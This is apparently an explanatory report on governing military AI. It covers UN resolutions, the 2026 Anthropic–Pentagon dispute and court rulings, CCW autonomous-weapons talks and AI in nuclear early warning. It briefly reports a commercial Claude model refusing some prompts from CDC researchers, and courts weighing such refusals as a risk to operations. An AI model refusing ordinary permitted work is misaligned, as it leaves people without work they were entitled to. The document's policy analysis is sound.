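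The UN General Assembly handles military AI in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The committee's first general text on the subject became resolution 79/239 in December 2024. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to use. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report back, concentrating on matters other than autonomous weapons, which states discuss separately. That leaves AI for decision support, logistics and intelligence analysis, which armies already use widely.

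Resolution 80/58 followed a year later. It urges states to work on the opportunities and dangers of military AI, on their own and together, and provides for three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The UN's disarmament office was to summarise the talks for the Assembly that autumn. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported that the First Committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it by 167 to 5, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

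The United States had supported the 2024 resolution. According to Klare, its delegation explained the change by warning of a path towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI. The warning overstates what the later resolution does, since it commissions a meeting and a summary and obliges no army to do anything. It is more reasonable as a prediction, because treaty talks often begin with a series of meetings, and many of the resolution's supporters want such talks.

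### Three tests for "military"

These texts rely on a distinction between military and civilian AI, but few of them define it. A use of AI might count as military because of who uses the system, what its makers built it for, or what effect it has on people. These three tests can give different results for the same software, such as a general-purpose language model trained mostly on ordinary text and available to any business.

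| Use | By user | By what its makers built it for | By effect | Under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An army plans deliveries of fuel and spare parts | Military | Civilian | Disputed: office work that may keep an offensive going | Exempt if the system serves only military purposes |
| An army asks which targets to strike first | Military | Civilian | Military | Exempt |
| City police search camera footage for one person | Civilian | Civilian | Civilian, though serious for that person | Covered |

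The user test is the easiest to apply because it is clear who signed the contract. Its weakness is that governments can move a task from one body to another. If an intelligence service searched the same camera footage for national security, the EU Act would no longer apply, although the person filmed would notice no difference. Whether the Act applies depends on the purpose, regardless of the type of user, but a government usually has a large say in what counts as a national security purpose.

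Classifying AI by what its makers intended works well for a missile's guidance software but badly for a language model. By that test, the list of targets in the second row is a civilian product. Developers also adapt general-purpose models for special uses, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov for national security customers, and that model falls somewhere between the two categories.

The effect test comes closest to what most people worry about, which is whether the software helps to kill, detain or watch someone. But a supplier often cannot know the effect at the time of sale. Logistics is a hard case because the same fuel can supply a field hospital or a tank column. A law could reasonably use the effect test to decide which uses need the strictest human checks, and the user test for narrower questions such as who may see classified records.

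### Reasons for keeping defence separate

European legislators had a constitutional reason to exclude military AI from the AI Act. Under the EU's founding treaty, national security is "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments had not given the EU control of their armies and were unlikely to do so through a product safety law, so a chapter on defence might well have stopped the whole Act from passing.

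Supporters also point out that armed forces already have their own body of law. It includes rules on attacks, and it requires states that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions to review new weapons before adopting them. The AI Act's preamble calls public international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This argument has some merit, because rules for a program that sorts job applications would be poorly suited to deciding whether an officer may bomb a bridge.

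Secrecy is another reason to separate military from civilian AI. For many high-risk systems, the AI Act requires companies to document how the system works and to register it, often in a public database. If an army published the conditions in which its software fails to recognise a tank, its enemies could use that information to hide their tanks.

These reasons do not justify the full scope of the exclusions. The law of armed conflict regulates attacks, but it does little to protect citizens from peacetime surveillance by their own government in the name of national security. Constitutional and human rights law can protect them, though much of it dates from before software could read everyone's messages at once. Secrecy is a poor reason to have no inspectors, because governments can use inspectors with security clearance. Parliaments have overseen intelligence agencies in closed sessions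 for decades.

The line is also hard to draw because the same models have both military and civilian uses. An army that buys a commercial model can benefit from whatever safety work civilian law required, but developers can remove safeguards for military customers. The public version of Claude has filters that can intervene when someone makes a harmful request, whereas Claude Gov only records a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see.

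Civilians bear much of the harm when military AI goes wrong, and they have few ways to seek redress. A patient injured by a faulty medical system can turn to a regulator or sue the maker, but a family in another country whose house was wrongly listed as a target is not a customer or a voter and usually cannot sue. Removing the military exclusion from the EU AI Act would not by itself give that family a remedy, but someone would at least have had to test the software and keep records.

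Where legislation does not apply, the only limits on military AI are the military's own rules and the terms its suppliers write into their contracts. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how much those terms may forbid.

### What happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the clearest account of the facts, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms of use were looser than the public's and permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans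 and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's AI contracts. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

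Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and told him "I think we are very close here".

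### What each side argues

Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic opposed using Claude for autonomous warfare because the model was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. His objection to surveillance would apply even to a perfect model. He argued that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would do little to resolve his concern. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it change suppliers.

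The Pentagon's main argument is that nobody outside the chain of command should be able to veto a lawful operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, any commander would find that arrangement hard to accept during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, supports the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a vital supplier reserving control over lawful military uses.

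Neither side said the dispute was about a planned operation. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. On his account, the two limits would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do at the time, but they would have restricted its freedom to change its mind later.

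"Lawful" is a fairly loose limit for that purpose, because American rules do not ban autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them. But a supplier's contract is an unsatisfying substitute for legislation. Amodei is not an elected official, his company had already dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiation, and a rival that wanted the business could offer a contract without any restrictions.

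The two sides have since described the dispute differently. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to a blog post about the interview, Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court record shows only the two limits at the time talks broke down. Michael may have been describing earlier terms, or reading the ban on autonomous warfare broadly.

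### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. One of these laws, Section 3252 of Title 10, the part of federal law on the armed forces, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She reasoned that Congress had written the law against covert tampering, whereas Anthropic had bargained openly. The government's lawyers had also stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into the copies of Claude that the military had installed.

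Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin acknowledged that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under that act by two votes to one. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it enough that the Pentagon reasonably feared Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation and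 that people might die as a result, without any hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 act as also requiring malice.

Part of the evidence for that fear was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin's order describes what appears to be the same episode. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, which declined some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority gave the refusals more weight than Lin did. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could restrict military operations even if the company cannot change the model afterwards.

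That reasoning gives legal force to a concern similar to Rep. John McGuire's that a model will refuse an order. It could also apply well beyond Anthropic, since every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that officials might now use the act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

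The difference between the statutes explains much of the split, but the courts also disagreed about why the government acted, despite working from largely the same record. Lin thought it wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court's majority thought it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to the company's campaigning on AI safety. Hegseth's announcement supports both readings, since he accuses Anthropic of "arrogance" and demands unrestricted access to its models within two paragraphs.

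### The position in early December 2026

Lin's permanent injunction remains in place, so the government cannot enforce the broader ban. The designation under the 2018 act is also in force, so the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts and tell contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Contractors have to act only if a contracting officer instructs them in writing, according to Mondaq.

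Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a prediction on.

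Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that in September Pentagon officials planned to shift all classified AI work away from Anthropic by October. Michael said in his November interview that the department no longer used Claude for war activities. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Reuters and Al Jazeera, reports that Anthropic puts its losses at billions of dollars in missed business. No court has confirmed that figure. Other parts of the government have stayed in touch with the company. In April the White House discussed working with it on Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws.

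A final victory for Anthropic would protect a company from punishment for insisting on limits to how its AI is used, but the Pentagon could still avoid those limits by buying from a supplier that accepts all lawful uses. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many to choose from.

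## Treaty talks on autonomous weapons and voluntary pledges between states

A supplier's contract can limit how one army uses one AI model, but limiting every army would require an agreement between states. Governments have been discussing such an agreement on autonomous weapons since 2013. By early December 2026 they had agreed on a working definition, a list of elements for a future text and a 2028 deadline for writing it, but not on any new binding rules.

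The talks take place under the CCW, the 1980 convention on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members add rules through protocols, which are separate agreements on particular weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that join it.

### A decade of mandates

In 2013 the members told their chairperson to hold an informal meeting of experts, and meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The members then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, and have renewed its mandate ever since.

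Those instructions became more specific over time. In December 2021 the members told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to United Nations (2022). In November 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to United Nations (2025). In diplomacy, an "instrument" can be any formal text, from a treaty to a declaration, so states could accept the mandate whether or not they wanted a treaty.

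Some disputes lasted the whole decade, including one over the word "lethal" in "lethal autonomous weapon systems". China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States all wanted to keep it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The word could matter a good deal in a treaty, because a weapon can break the law of war without killing anyone, for example by blinding people or wrecking a water plant.

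### How one state can stop a text

The CCW decides by consensus, so a text passes unless a member objects. A state that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent, but if it objects, the other 127 cannot outvote it.

Delegations that want an agreement also leave out of the text whatever they expect an opponent to refuse. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported that any deal was therefore likely to contain only modest terms that all sides could accept.

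A state may have reason to block a protocol that it could simply decline to join, because the protocol can affect states outside it. A treaty may discourage their allies from buying a weapon, or make using the weapon look disreputable. India told a CCW meeting in September 2026 that "stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided", which suggests it has this effect in mind.

Supporters of the consensus rule say that it keeps the military powers in the talks. Japan made this point at the same meeting, and India called the CCW the right forum because it brings those powers together with a wider membership. But the rule also allows a single state to block new restrictions that every other state supports.

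### What the General Assembly votes show

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so it gives a better picture of what most governments want. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons do not bind states and cannot change the CCW's mandate. Each resolution goes first to the Assembly's First Committee and then to the full Assembly, or plenary. All UN members may vote at both stages, but attendance differs and some states change their vote in between.

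| Year | What the resolution sought | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Plenary: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York, open to all UN members | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | Completion of the CCW's elements, with a view to negotiations | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
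| 2026 | Negotiation of rules | 163, 5, 9 | Expected in December |

Austria and 42 co-sponsors introduced the first resolution, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Its support fell by 12 votes between the two stages in 2023, mainly because ten fewer states voted in the plenary rather than because of hostility to the text. Niger also moved from opposition to abstention.

Support stayed at around 160 votes as the resolutions became more demanding. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) presented that year's text as a step towards future negotiations. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a text that urged governments to negotiate, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

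The most important change was by the United States, which voted for the resolution in the committee in 2023, as *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reported, but voted against in 2025 and 2026. Russia and Belarus also opposed the 2026 text, as did Israel and North Korea, which had abstained in 2023. India voted no in 2023 but was not among the five opponents in 2026. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained in both years.

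American policy on a treaty changed less than the votes suggest. The Biden administration had already resisted a treaty in 2024. According to Human Rights Watch, that year's resolution left out a mandate to negotiate because a few states, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed it. Later resolutions moved closer to what Washington had long opposed, while the Trump administration became more hostile to UN work on military AI in general.

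Russia has been more consistent. In 2023 it complained that the Assembly's resolution would undermine the CCW's expert group, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The complaint has some merit, because a second forum lets states get around an opponent in the first, which is also why supporters of a treaty wanted a second forum.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

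The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental" when he presented it to CCW members the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript with no official status, records his speech and the reactions of more than 20 governments.

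The elements start with a characterisation, or working definition, of the weapon. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described it as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" able to identify, select and engage a target. The American delegation said the group had long been unable to find a description that covered neither too much nor too little.

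The rest follows what diplomats call a two-tier approach. The first tier prohibits some weapons and the second regulates the others.

| Subject | Agreed | Dropped or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | A general restatement of what the law of war forbids | Specific bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people |
| Human role | Control and human judgement, to ensure that attacks comply with the law | Human authorisation of major changes to a weapon's mission or targets |
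| Reducing risk | Measures from design to use, including against bias, so that people can understand a weapon's likely effects | Reliability, predictability, explainability and traceability; legal review after a weapon is modified |
| Responsibility | People remain accountable and cannot transfer that to a machine | How to put accountability into practice |
| Legal status | None; the elements do not bind states | Whether the final instrument will bind them |

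Delegations disagreed about how much of the first tier the report kept. France said it contained clear prohibitions, while Cuba regretted that the two-tier approach was missing. Brazil's account helps to explain the difference. It said the language on prohibitions had been clear in earlier drafts but was diluted in the last one, which no longer recognised a ban on weapons "whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited". The report keeps the two-tier structure, but its prohibitions add little to existing law.

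If an officer sent a drone to attack tanks and its software widened the target description during the flight to include lorries, one of the dropped elements would have required a person to authorise that change. Under the agreed text, a government could argue that the officer had exercised enough judgement at launch, particularly since the text, as Italy described it, lets people exercise control "directly or indirectly".

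Austria blamed "a few delegations" for proposing fundamental changes at the last minute. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news outlet, reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The United States said the gaps remained because the group had needed more time on several subjects. Both accounts may be true, since late objections would leave little time to reach agreement.

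Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen announced on 5 September that 128 states had reached the agreement. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November and had to decide what to do with the elements.

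Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding treaty. They wanted states to agree on it within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine. In early September, Brazil had already called for negotiations on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria had done so for the African members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Ireland said that together these states were a majority of the CCW's members.

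In October, the United States had proposed a rival five-year process to write a non-binding instrument. The conference therefore began with the two timetables four years apart and states disagreeing about what kind of text to write.

Russia prevented the conference from adopting its agenda on the first day by demanding that observers, which include non-member states and organisations, speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, but the meeting had to adjourn, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Excélsior linked the dispute to Russia's wish to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russia's objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings that week.

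Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had acted in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relayed The Guardian's report, also described the Egyptian delegation shouting at the conference president on the last day because several non-member states had no place in the talks.

News reports conflict on where France and Germany stood. Antena 3 lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among countries that opposed a binding law, whereas IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, includes both in a group of at least 50 countries that wanted a timetable for binding rules. In a September statement that fits neither account perfectly, France said that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that it would work with everyone on a mandate that could win consensus.

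The conference reached agreement shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument by consensus. According to Anews, the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that people might view it pessimistically. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that funds work on international law, described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. The week's disputes also kept the members from reviewing how well states were following the convention's existing rules.

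### "Elaborate an instrument" or "negotiate a treaty"

The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The members settled on a softer verb. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives it as "develop", while most English-language reports use "elaborate".

To "negotiate" usually means to bargain over a text that governments expect to adopt. To "elaborate" can mean the same thing, but it can also mean technical drafting that commits nobody to an outcome, so the verb alone doesn't reliably predict what will happen. In 2019, for example, the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted a binding treaty five years later.

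That committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas the CCW's experts have instructions to write an "instrument" and could meet the 2028 deadline with a set of guidelines. A mandate to negotiate a treaty would have settled the instrument's legal status at the start, leaving states to argue about its content. Under the adopted mandate, states will also argue about its legal status, and any member can block an answer it dislikes.

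The mandate still goes further than the previous one, under which the experts produced elements of an instrument from 2024 to 2026. They now have to write the instrument itself. Thöni expects the work to clarify which weapons states may prohibit and which they may regulate under the law of war. Nakamitsu said the route to a binding text was "still open". So far, states have agreed to draft a proposal by a set date.

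### The case for a binding treaty

Supporters of a treaty seldom set out their whole argument in one place. It has four premises.

1. The law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but its general rules do not settle which of these weapons are unlawful or how much human control is enough.
2. If each state answers those questions alone, the answers will differ, and states will be under pressure to choose rules that do not hold back their own forces.
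3. A treaty would create common duties, and states would take those more seriously than a pledge.
4. The weapons are already spreading, and armies will find them harder to give up once they depend on them.

If the premises are true, states should negotiate now and resolve the remaining disagreements as they go.

#### Russia: existing law is enough

Russia told the September meeting that international law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepts that people must control such weapons but wants each state to decide how. It added that the weapons can reduce harm in war.

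The law of war already covers these weapons, as Russia says, but it appears to be less clear than Russia suggests. When experts tried to write it down, they could not agree on a sentence about weapons with unforeseeable effects. The American delegation, which also opposes a binding treaty, largely conceded this lack of clarity when it said the group needed to explain further how existing rules apply.

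The Red Cross made a related criticism of the September report, saying it mostly restates general principles and gives no specific guidance to the people who build and use these weapons. The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans outright both autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict or control and those that target people directly.

#### The United States: more time and more expertise

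In September the United States said that developing an instrument would require even more detailed legal and technical work than before, but it did not argue against a treaty as such. It suggested a multi-year mandate, more sessions each year and subgroups on particular issues. It also wanted governments to voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law to these weapons. By November it had made clear that it preferred guidelines to binding rules.

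The American request has some merit. A treaty with a badly drafted definition could ban a ship's missile defences or fail to cover a drone that hunts people, and lawyers who have never seen such a system may not notice the mistake. Sharing national practice would also be useful whatever kind of instrument states adopt.

Treaty supporters answer that negotiations can include experts. Norway pointed out that the CCW did this in the early 2000s, when states negotiated a protocol on unexploded munitions. According to RBC-Ukraine, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that states can agree a treaty in 15 months and rejected spending five years on one. The Red Cross said the expert group's old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". It argued that governments should settle the open questions in negotiations rather than use them as a reason for delay.

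Panama, which supported a treaty, proposed cutting the group's annual meetings to five days if states merely repeated the old mandate, while a leading opponent of binding rules asked for more time for talks.

#### India and Israel

India objected that the technology is changing quickly and that rules should not impede legitimate research or peaceful uses. It also said that states "inhabit different security realities", which implies that a country with hostile neighbours may need weapons that others can do without. It favoured more structured discussion, in which states would also compare how they apply the agreed elements at home.

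The worry about research would be a good objection to a treaty that banned a technique, such as software that recognises objects in camera images. It is a weaker objection to the Red Cross's proposed bans, which concern what a weapon does and whom it attacks, because civilian firms could still develop image recognition under either one. The objection about security is harder to answer, because a state that gives up a useful weapon takes a risk if its enemy does not.

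Israel's delegate said much less. He praised the CCW as the most appropriate forum and insisted that the September report did not prejudge the nature of any outcome, but he gave no reason for opposing a binding treaty. Israel showed its position more clearly a few weeks later, when it voted against the General Assembly's resolution.

#### China's position

China briefly welcomed the September report and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French research institute Ifri told Excélsior that Beijing keeps its position deliberately ambiguous, since it favours a binding instrument only once conditions have "matured". Antena 3 counted China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

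As long as Russia and the United States object, China risks little by abstaining in New York and raising no public objection in Geneva. China's real view would become clearer if both countries dropped their opposition.

#### Would a treaty work without the major powers?

Although Singapore would like binding rules eventually, it told the September meeting that a treaty could hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out. This is probably the most serious difficulty, and it challenges the third premise.

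The record of other weapons treaties is mixed. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but more than 160 states did, and the trade in such mines largely stopped. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states, however, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty that only some states join can apparently change what many armies buy in peacetime, but its members are most likely to leave when they expect war.

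#### Are the weapons already in use?

Experts say there is no evidence yet that armies are using fully autonomous lethal weapons, IBTimes UK reported, citing the news agency DPA. But activists told reporters that drones able to strike independently had already appeared in a few conflict zones, and Ireland said in September that armies were "increasingly" using autonomous systems.

The disagreement may last, since outsiders often cannot tell how autonomous an attack was. But the case for acting early does not require proof of widespread use, because a weapon is easier to ban when few armies own it. The CCW's members have done this once, banning blinding laser weapons in 1995 before any army had used them widely.

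Before the conference, the UN human rights office gave another reason for urgency, warning that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reported. A treaty would not bind criminals, but it could reduce the number of factories making weapons they could buy.

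### Leaving the CCW

The CCW's members last agreed to restrict how armies use a type of weapon in 1996, when they tightened their rules on mines. They also adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003, but it deals with clearing up after a war. Because of that protocol, Antena 3 exaggerates slightly when it reports that the CCW has adopted no new law on weapons in 30 years.

Governments frustrated by the consensus rule have negotiated weapons treaties in other forums before. A group of states negotiated the mine ban outside the UN, and another group did the same for the ban on cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly can also adopt a treaty by majority vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at a conference.

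Several CCW members object to moving the talks to another forum. Russia, which would lose its veto, called discussion elsewhere counterproductive, and India warned against parallel sets of rules. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but also cautioned against the move, because it fears that splitting the talks could deepen the divisions and lose the participation of the major powers.

The 163 votes in October show that a majority in the Assembly could probably start a negotiation if it chose to, but it is unclear how many of those states would sign the resulting treaty. A government can vote for a resolution without giving anything up, whereas a treaty might restrict drones its army has already ordered.

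The new mandate makes states that favour a treaty less likely to leave the talks early. They would find it hard to justify leaving a process that has just begun, and opponents can cite that process whenever someone proposes an alternative. If the experts fail to agree by 2028, or agree only on guidelines, supporters of a treaty will have a much stronger reason to leave.

### Voluntary pledges

States have also made legally non-binding pledges on military AI. These pledges are broader in scope than the CCW talks because they cover decision-support systems, logistics and intelligence as well as weapons.

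The United States wrote the best known of these voluntary pledges, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It presented a draft in February 2023 and launched the final version with its first group of supporters that November. By late 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed it, including Japan, South Korea and most of NATO, but China, Russia and India had not.

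Governments that endorse the declaration promise to carry out legal reviews of military AI and to have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses. They also promise to train the people who operate the systems, test the systems for their intended purposes, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Much of this resembles rules the Pentagon had already set for itself. The declaration does not ban any weapons, and each government judges its own compliance.

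The second set of pledges comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Summit | Text | Support | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A call to action on responsible military use of AI | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite; Israel attended but did not sign |
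| Seoul, September 2024 | A "Blueprint for Action", which calls for human involvement and risk assessment | About 60 states, including the United States | China attended but did not endorse it |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Twenty principles, including human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training | 35 of the 85 states that attended | The United States and China |

Many states supported the first text partly because it required little of them. The later texts were more detailed, and first China and then the United States did not endorse them. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, which is at war, signed at A Coruña, so the principles still have the support of several states with advanced armed forces.

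Voluntary pledges can do some good. An officer who has to write a testing policy can copy one that 30 governments have accepted, and states that compare their methods may find mistakes before a war exposes them. Pledges are also quicker to revise than a treaty when the technology changes. But a government can quietly drop a pledge when it becomes inconvenient, and nobody outside may find out.

The United States' stated preference for guidelines at Geneva is therefore open to some doubt. Eight months before it proposed five years of work on a non-binding text for autonomous weapons, it declined to sign a finished non-binding text on military AI. It may have had specific objections to the Spanish principles, and a narrower document on weapons might suit it better. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the wider problem at A Coruña as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments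 want responsible limits on military AI but each is afraid of accepting them while its adversaries do not.

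## Nuclear weapons: keeping the launch decision with people

Nuclear weapons come first on the UN's 1948 list of weapons of mass destruction, and armed forces control all of them. AI could cause mass deaths by helping to convince a government that an attack has begun, even without creating a new weapon or helping a terrorist. Governments have responded mainly by pledging that people will decide whether to launch, but most of those pledges cover only part of the process that leads to a launch.

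### Four tasks AI could take on

Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of sensors, computers, radio links and people that a government uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders. AI could take on four tasks in this network.

- *Early warning:* software sorts satellite and radar data and estimates whether a flash or a moving object is a missile.
- *Communications:* software reroutes messages when links fail, looks for intruders and checks that an order is genuine.
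- *Planning advice:* software ranks the possible responses and predicts what the enemy would do next.
- *The order to launch:* software sends the order itself.

A "human in the loop" is a person who must act before a system can proceed. When leaders promise one for nuclear weapons, they usually mean that a person will give the order to launch. A country could keep that promise while software largely carried out the other three tasks, and the US military wants some help of this kind. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. According to Klare, many experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" such systems and lead to a hasty launch.

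Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, a commentary of January 2026, suggests that hardly any reasonable person would argue for letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, came close in 2019 when they proposed an AI-based system with responses chosen in advance, because faster missiles might leave a president too little time to react. People also cite speed as a reason to automate missile interceptors, but the argument is much weaker for nuclear weapons, because an interceptor that fires by mistake destroys one object, while a mistaken nuclear launch could start a nuclear war.

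### A false alarm with a person in charge

Suppose an early-warning system uses AI to assess 1,000 ambiguous events a year, such as rocket tests, fires and reflections of sunlight. It never misses a real attack, and it mistakes a harmless event for an attack only once in 10,000 times. It will still raise a false alarm about once every ten years. If a real attack comes once a century, ten of the system's 11 alarms in that century will be false.

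One night the system reports five incoming missiles. The duty officer knows that the software correctly classifies about 99.99% of harmless events, so he may conclude that an attack is almost certain. On these figures, the probability is about 9%. A second program treats the first one's assessment as fact and recommends launching the country's land-based missiles before the enemy can destroy them. The president has perhaps ten minutes to decide, which is too little time to examine the satellite data, and the two programs appear to agree.

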